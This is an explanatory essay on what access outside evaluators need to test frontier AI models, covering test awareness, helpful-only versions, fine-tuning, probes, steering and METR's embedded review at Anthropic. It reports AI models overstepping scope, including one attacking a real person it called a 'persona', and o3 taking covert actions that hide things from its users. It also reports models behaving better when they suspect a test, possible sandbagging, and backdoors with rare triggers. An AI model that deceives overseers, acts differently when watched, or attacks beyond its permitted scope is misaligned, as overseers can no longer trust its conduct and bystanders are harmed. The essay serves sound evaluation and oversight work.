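### Why overstepping still counts

Tests of conduct have a similar asymmetry. An agent may behave well because it is aware of being tested, but one that attacks a bystander's project has shown that it will do so in at least that situation. This behaviour isn't safe even if the agent thought the bystander was simulated, which is the usual objection, because a model can reach that conclusion wrongly. In July, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" while it was attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use, and they advise evaluators to treat overstepping as important evidence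 whatever the model writes about its surroundings in its reasoning. Souly and colleagues also count an attack outside the stated scope as a failure to follow instructions, whether or not the target exists.

The objection is stronger against the percentages. If Astra oversteps more readily because it detects the simulation, 29.2% overstates the real-world rate by an unknown amount. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because one may detect the simulation more often than another. Such differences matter least for findings where the researchers kept the model the same and changed one thing, such as adding the sentence about scope.

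More realistic tests can narrow the gap. Replays start from a transcript from a real network, and OpenAI's simulation uses real tasks set by its staff. A live internet connection is the most realistic option, but it led to the July incident, and AISI has since become more careful with it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept the internet off for all its tests on its hardest range. That protects people outside the test, but an agent with no connection can't attack them, so the fact that it doesn't is no evidence of what it would do online.

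## Which further access each claim needs

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 attacked anyone in AISI's simulation, and AISI could tell their motives apart only because it had the models' full reasoning. Fine-tuning access can help show whether a model lacks an ability or just doesn't display it, and an outsider needs the company's records to learn which servers its agents can already reach. Each kind of access takes up the developer's staff time or exposes some of its secrets, so evaluators have to justify it by the claim they want to make.

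### Switching off filters and refusals

A developer can switch off its safety classifiers for one evaluator, so that runs no longer end when a filter mistakes a network scan for an attack. The model itself may still refuse, so evaluators also ask for a helpful-only model, which lacks the training to decline harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues argue that having both lets an evaluator better estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities and how much protection the safeguards provide.

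Suppose an agent takes over a simulated network in 2 of 30 runs with the commercial product, 9 of 30 with the classifiers off, and 21 of 30 with a helpful-only version. In that case, the safeguards caused most of the commercial product's 28 failures. The evaluator can't be sure exactly how many, because the helpful-only version was trained differently and may also differ in skill.

A helpful-only model is a poor choice for testing conduct. Its developer has left out training that might have stopped it from, for example, using the administrator's password without permission, so its misconduct is weak evidence of how the model that customers use would behave.

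Developers can also share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If an early checkpoint often repairs the web server and the finished model rarely does, later training may have suppressed the ability without removing it. That would be a good reason to try fine-tuning.

### Reading and editing the reasoning

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered an assurance checklist, a set of questions about matters that METR couldn't test itself. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

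Access to a model's reasoning can reveal that it gave up on a task because it thought it lacked permission. A checklist can cover facts that no number of runs would reveal, such as whether the company's training taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning.

An attestation is easy for the company to provide and reveals almost nothing to competitors, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. Even an honest attestation can be misleading, because if OpenAI's own testers had used a poor scaffold, their results would still have matched METR's, but both would have been too low.

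Researchers can learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, in which a model hides something relevant from the people it works for. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

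Both changes go in the direction one would expect if o3 behaved better when it suspected a test. Their sizes are less certain, because a model may react oddly to reasoning it didn't write. Researchers can't run this experiment with an ordinary API key.

### Fine-tuning

In elicitation by fine-tuning, the evaluator collects a few hundred transcripts of successful work on similar tasks, trains the model to imitate them, and tests it on tasks it hasn't seen. This training changes the model's weights, which prompting doesn't do, and can help when the model has the knowledge but uses the wrong format, stops too early or holds back.

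Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which training a model further or changing its internal state uncovered dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour that prompting had missed entirely. Much of this work used models whose weights anyone can download. It is good evidence that prompting can fail to bring out an ability, but it doesn't establish how often that happens with the latest commercial models.

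Fine-tuning may teach the skill instead of revealing it. An evaluator can partly check this by training a much weaker model on the same transcripts. If the weaker model improves just as much, the transcripts probably taught the skill. If it barely improves, the stronger model must have relied partly on abilities it already had. The distinction matters less for misuse, because someone who had stolen the weights could fine-tune them too. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable where users can already modify the model.

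When fine-tuning fails, the evaluator has stronger evidence that the model can't do the task. This isn't proof, because different training examples might have worked.

### Log-probabilities

Some interfaces report the probabilities of possible next tokens as logarithms, called log-probabilities. If a model would begin its reply with a particular word once in 1,000 times, an evaluator who samples replies needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that word at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator needs only one call, which would return ln(0.001), or about −6.9, provided that the interface reports such unlikely tokens.

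To find the probability of a whole command, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. Suppose the command that opens the file containing the cloud password has five tokens, with probabilities 0.02, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The product is about 0.0065, so from that point in the transcript the model would type this command about once in 154 replies.

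Log-probabilities greatly reduce the sampling needed to measure short answers, but they help much less with long agent tasks, for two reasons. Many different commands can open a file that contains a password, so the probability of any one of them is only a lower limit on how often the model would read the password. A reasoning model also writes a lot of text before it chooses a command, and the command's probability applies only to that particular text, so the evaluator still has to sample many versions of the reasoning and average over them.

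### Activations and gradients

With access to activations, the evaluator can build a probe, a simple formula that looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers. To look for test awareness, the evaluator might write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the situation is obviously a test, record the activations for each, and find the weights *w* that best separate them. For a new run with activations *a*, the probe then calculates

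P(test-aware) = σ(w · a + c)

where *w · a* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, *c* is a constant, and σ again turns a number into a probability.

Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes built from contrasting prompts and a tool that puts activations into words. Apollo Research reports finding unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed in its reasoning. Another of Anthropic's methods, which translates activations into text, found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time. If these methods work, someone who reads only the reasoning will miss most cases.

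The accuracy of probes for test awareness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the runs in which the model was aware of being tested. Suppose the model is aware in 6.5% of runs, and a probe flags 80% of those runs and 5% of the others. Only about 53% of its flags would be correct. If the model were aware in 0.8% of runs, about 11% of the flags would be correct.

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations. Anthropic weakened the patterns related to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is better evidence than a probe alone because it links the patterns to what the model does. But steering may disturb other things, so a careful evaluator would also try a random change of the same size for comparison and check that the model can still do ordinary work.

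Gradients could help find a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, too many for an evaluator to try. Gradients show how small changes to the input would affect the output, so they can guide a search towards a suspicious input, though the search may not find one.

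### Records, staff and deployment logs

Even complete access to the weights wouldn't show whether anyone has connected the model to a cloud account. To find that out, an evaluator needs the system prompt, the list of tools, the credentials each agent can use, and the rules about which actions need a person's approval. The system prompt also helps in interpreting test results. Charnock and colleagues point out that it can show whether a model failed to answer because it lacked the ability or because its instructions forbade it.

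Logs of real use provide evidence tests can't, because they record agents doing real jobs. If a company's logs contain 100,000 comparable, independent runs and no case of an agent renting a machine without being asked, the usual upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 100,000. If the monitoring would have caught only half of such cases, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. The evaluator therefore has to examine the monitoring as well as the logs. The logs also cover only the situations that arose while the company was keeping them.

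Staff may know things that nobody wrote down, for example that everyone ignores an approval rule when a deadline is near. Their general impressions are less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its claim about automated research wasn't adequately supported, partly because the report relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

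### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, tools and permissions, training topics, assertions about internal tests, details of the safety filters | At least 20 business days |
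| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, methods behind the internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters | Contents of the training data, design of the scaffold, full test reports and transcripts, internal access rules for staff | More than 20 business days |

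The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. The levels are the paper's interpretation of the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. They are based on public information, so some evaluators may already have more access than the paper reports.

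The access levels suit questions about dangerous capabilities better than questions about what a company's agents are doing today, because none of them includes interviews with staff or logs of the company's own use.

The EU code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while METR's guide to elicitation assumes as much work as a small, experienced team could do in a month. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed, so they will mostly find the obvious problems.

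Giving evaluators more time delays the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, and the version it releases may then differ too much from the one the evaluators tested. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since log-probabilities reduce the number of samples needed. More detailed information about the model can also help evaluators put their results in context faster, although a team with only a few days may not have time to read much of it.

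### Is sampling enough?

Bucknall and Trager (2023) found that sampling (sending prompts and reading the replies) gave outside researchers enough access for many evaluations of that time. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Both can be right, because evaluators in 2023 mostly wanted to find out what models could do, and an evaluator who sees a model repair a server knows it can do so without examining its activations.

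Sampling is weakest as evidence for claims that a model can't or won't do something. Apollo Research argues that evaluators must now assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This goes too far, since test awareness can't explain away a task the model completed without cheating, but it is a good argument for distrusting tests in which the model didn't do the thing in question.

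Apollo tests models for all the leading developers and would benefit from the access it asks for, which is a reason to look closely at its evidence. But the o3 experiment and Anthropic's probes do support its main point. At minimum, Apollo wants access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It also asks for parity with a developer's own staff, so if they use steering to reduce test awareness, outsiders should get something equivalent. Parity is sensible because the developer has already built the method and thinks it worth using, though the rule would not require much of a developer that does little testing.

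White-box methods are still immature. They have been most useful on open models, and Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted them on a closed model. A team with 20 days might spend most of that time building a probe and deciding whether to trust its results. A second scaffold and some fine-tuning would probably be a better use of the time for a question about server repair.

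Further access also creates security risks. Someone could misuse a helpful-only model to get help with a cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up substantial credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, and the stolen key worked only for public models. A similar theft from a team that held fine-tuning data for eliciting cyberattacks could do far more harm.

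Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. They can let evaluators run white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or have evaluators work on site. Temporary accounts and records of every action also help. These measures take staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as the other main drawback of granting access. They still consider AL2 feasible for leading companies, and OpenAI had already let some outsiders fine-tune a model by 2023.

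In most cases, it makes sense to ask for unfiltered models, raw reasoning and fine-tuning before asking for access to activations. The order changes when the question is whether a model is hiding something, because the model could keep it hidden even from evaluators with all three.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much more an evaluator can learn with access to a company's records and staff. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from its use of AI in its own research.

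According to METR's account, quoted at length by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the agents' spending on them;
- figures for training compute, efficiency and headcount;
- surveys of staff, counts of code changes, and total spending on AI agents;
- internal documents on research contributions that AI had made autonomously;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand.

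Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to the internal systems or the unreleased models. For those models, METR relied heavily on scores that Anthropic supplied. It could analyse the scores in new ways, but that isn't the same as running the models in its own sandbox.

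Three of the unreleased models appear in the report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. When these models are included, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

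The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

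Anthropic's public system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already given an acceleration of 1.7. METR attributes its higher figure to the newer, unreleased models, but the difference is small compared with the confidence interval. The access helped more with explaining the acceleration than with measuring it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which an outsider without the company's figures could hardly establish.

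METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the causes simply add up, the pace without AI's contribution would have risen by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.9, since 20% of the extra 0.9 is 0.18. METR calls the 80% estimate very uncertain, so the 1.2 is also very uncertain.

The most relevant finding for judging autonomy comes from Anthropic staff, who told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, though METR saw some signs that this would change soon. METR could not have learned this through an API. But the evidence comes largely from interviews and company documents and concerns research, so it doesn't establish what the same agents could do on a server if left alone. Staff also reported in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR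 treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought.

### What readers of the assessment can't see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

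Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is serious, but a company could use it to hide almost any evidence of rapid progress, and readers can't judge whether Anthropic applied it too widely.

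A smaller example shows how private documents can qualify a public claim. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher overall figure as plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording did, though that wording wasn't false.

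The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A trusted reviewer who compares the redacted and full versions of a report can limit the damage from redactions by at least telling the public whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind. Anthropic let a reviewer compare both versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full version of METR's November report.

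### Who may publish what

On 15 October, while METR's assessment was under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement for outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers the company is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
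| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report.

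Evaluators need the right to publish as much as they need access, because evidence they can't share does little for anyone else. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. METR then proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

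Earlier terms were stricter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, which is mildly reassuring about this review. But an unused veto can still affect results if reviewers soften a criticism in advance or decline a job on those terms.

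It is unclear whether the new rules would have produced a fuller report in November. "Model architecture" is a fairly narrow category, but a company could argue that much of its knowledge about training belongs there. METR can now dispute such a claim in public, but it can't reveal the passage in question.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts cited by Reuters regard as a threat to independence. METR accepts no payment for its work, but developers give it access and free use of their models, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

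The small size of the audit team is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because just keeping up with its internal documents would take most of their time. He still prefers the arrangement to none. A team that small could check a narrow claim quite well, such as one about which agents can create cloud accounts without approval, but it could not vouch for everything the company's agents do.

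### The least access for each claim

The second row below covers the claim that the model can't do the task even when a capable team tries hard to get it to, which is a stronger claim than that some runs failed. The last row describes what it would take to support a claim that the rate is low in settings the evaluator specifies, because no amount of access would support an unlimited promise about future conduct.

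| Claim | Least access that could support it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do task X | An API key, a sandbox, and a transcript of an honest success | How reliably it would succeed, and how much the scaffold or a hosted tool contributed |
| The model cannot do task X | Filters off, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, fine-tuning and at least 20 business days (roughly AL2); activations too if there are signs of sandbagging | A better scaffold, different training examples or a larger budget might bring success |
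| The company has equipped the model to do task X internally | Records of tools, credentials and approval rules, plus logs and staff interviews to check them against | Records may omit informal access, and permissions can change overnight |
| The model would not do task X unasked | The model as deployed, its raw reasoning, logs of real use, and activations or steering to check for test awareness | Rare triggers, unfamiliar situations, the influence of other agents, and anything the monitoring missed |
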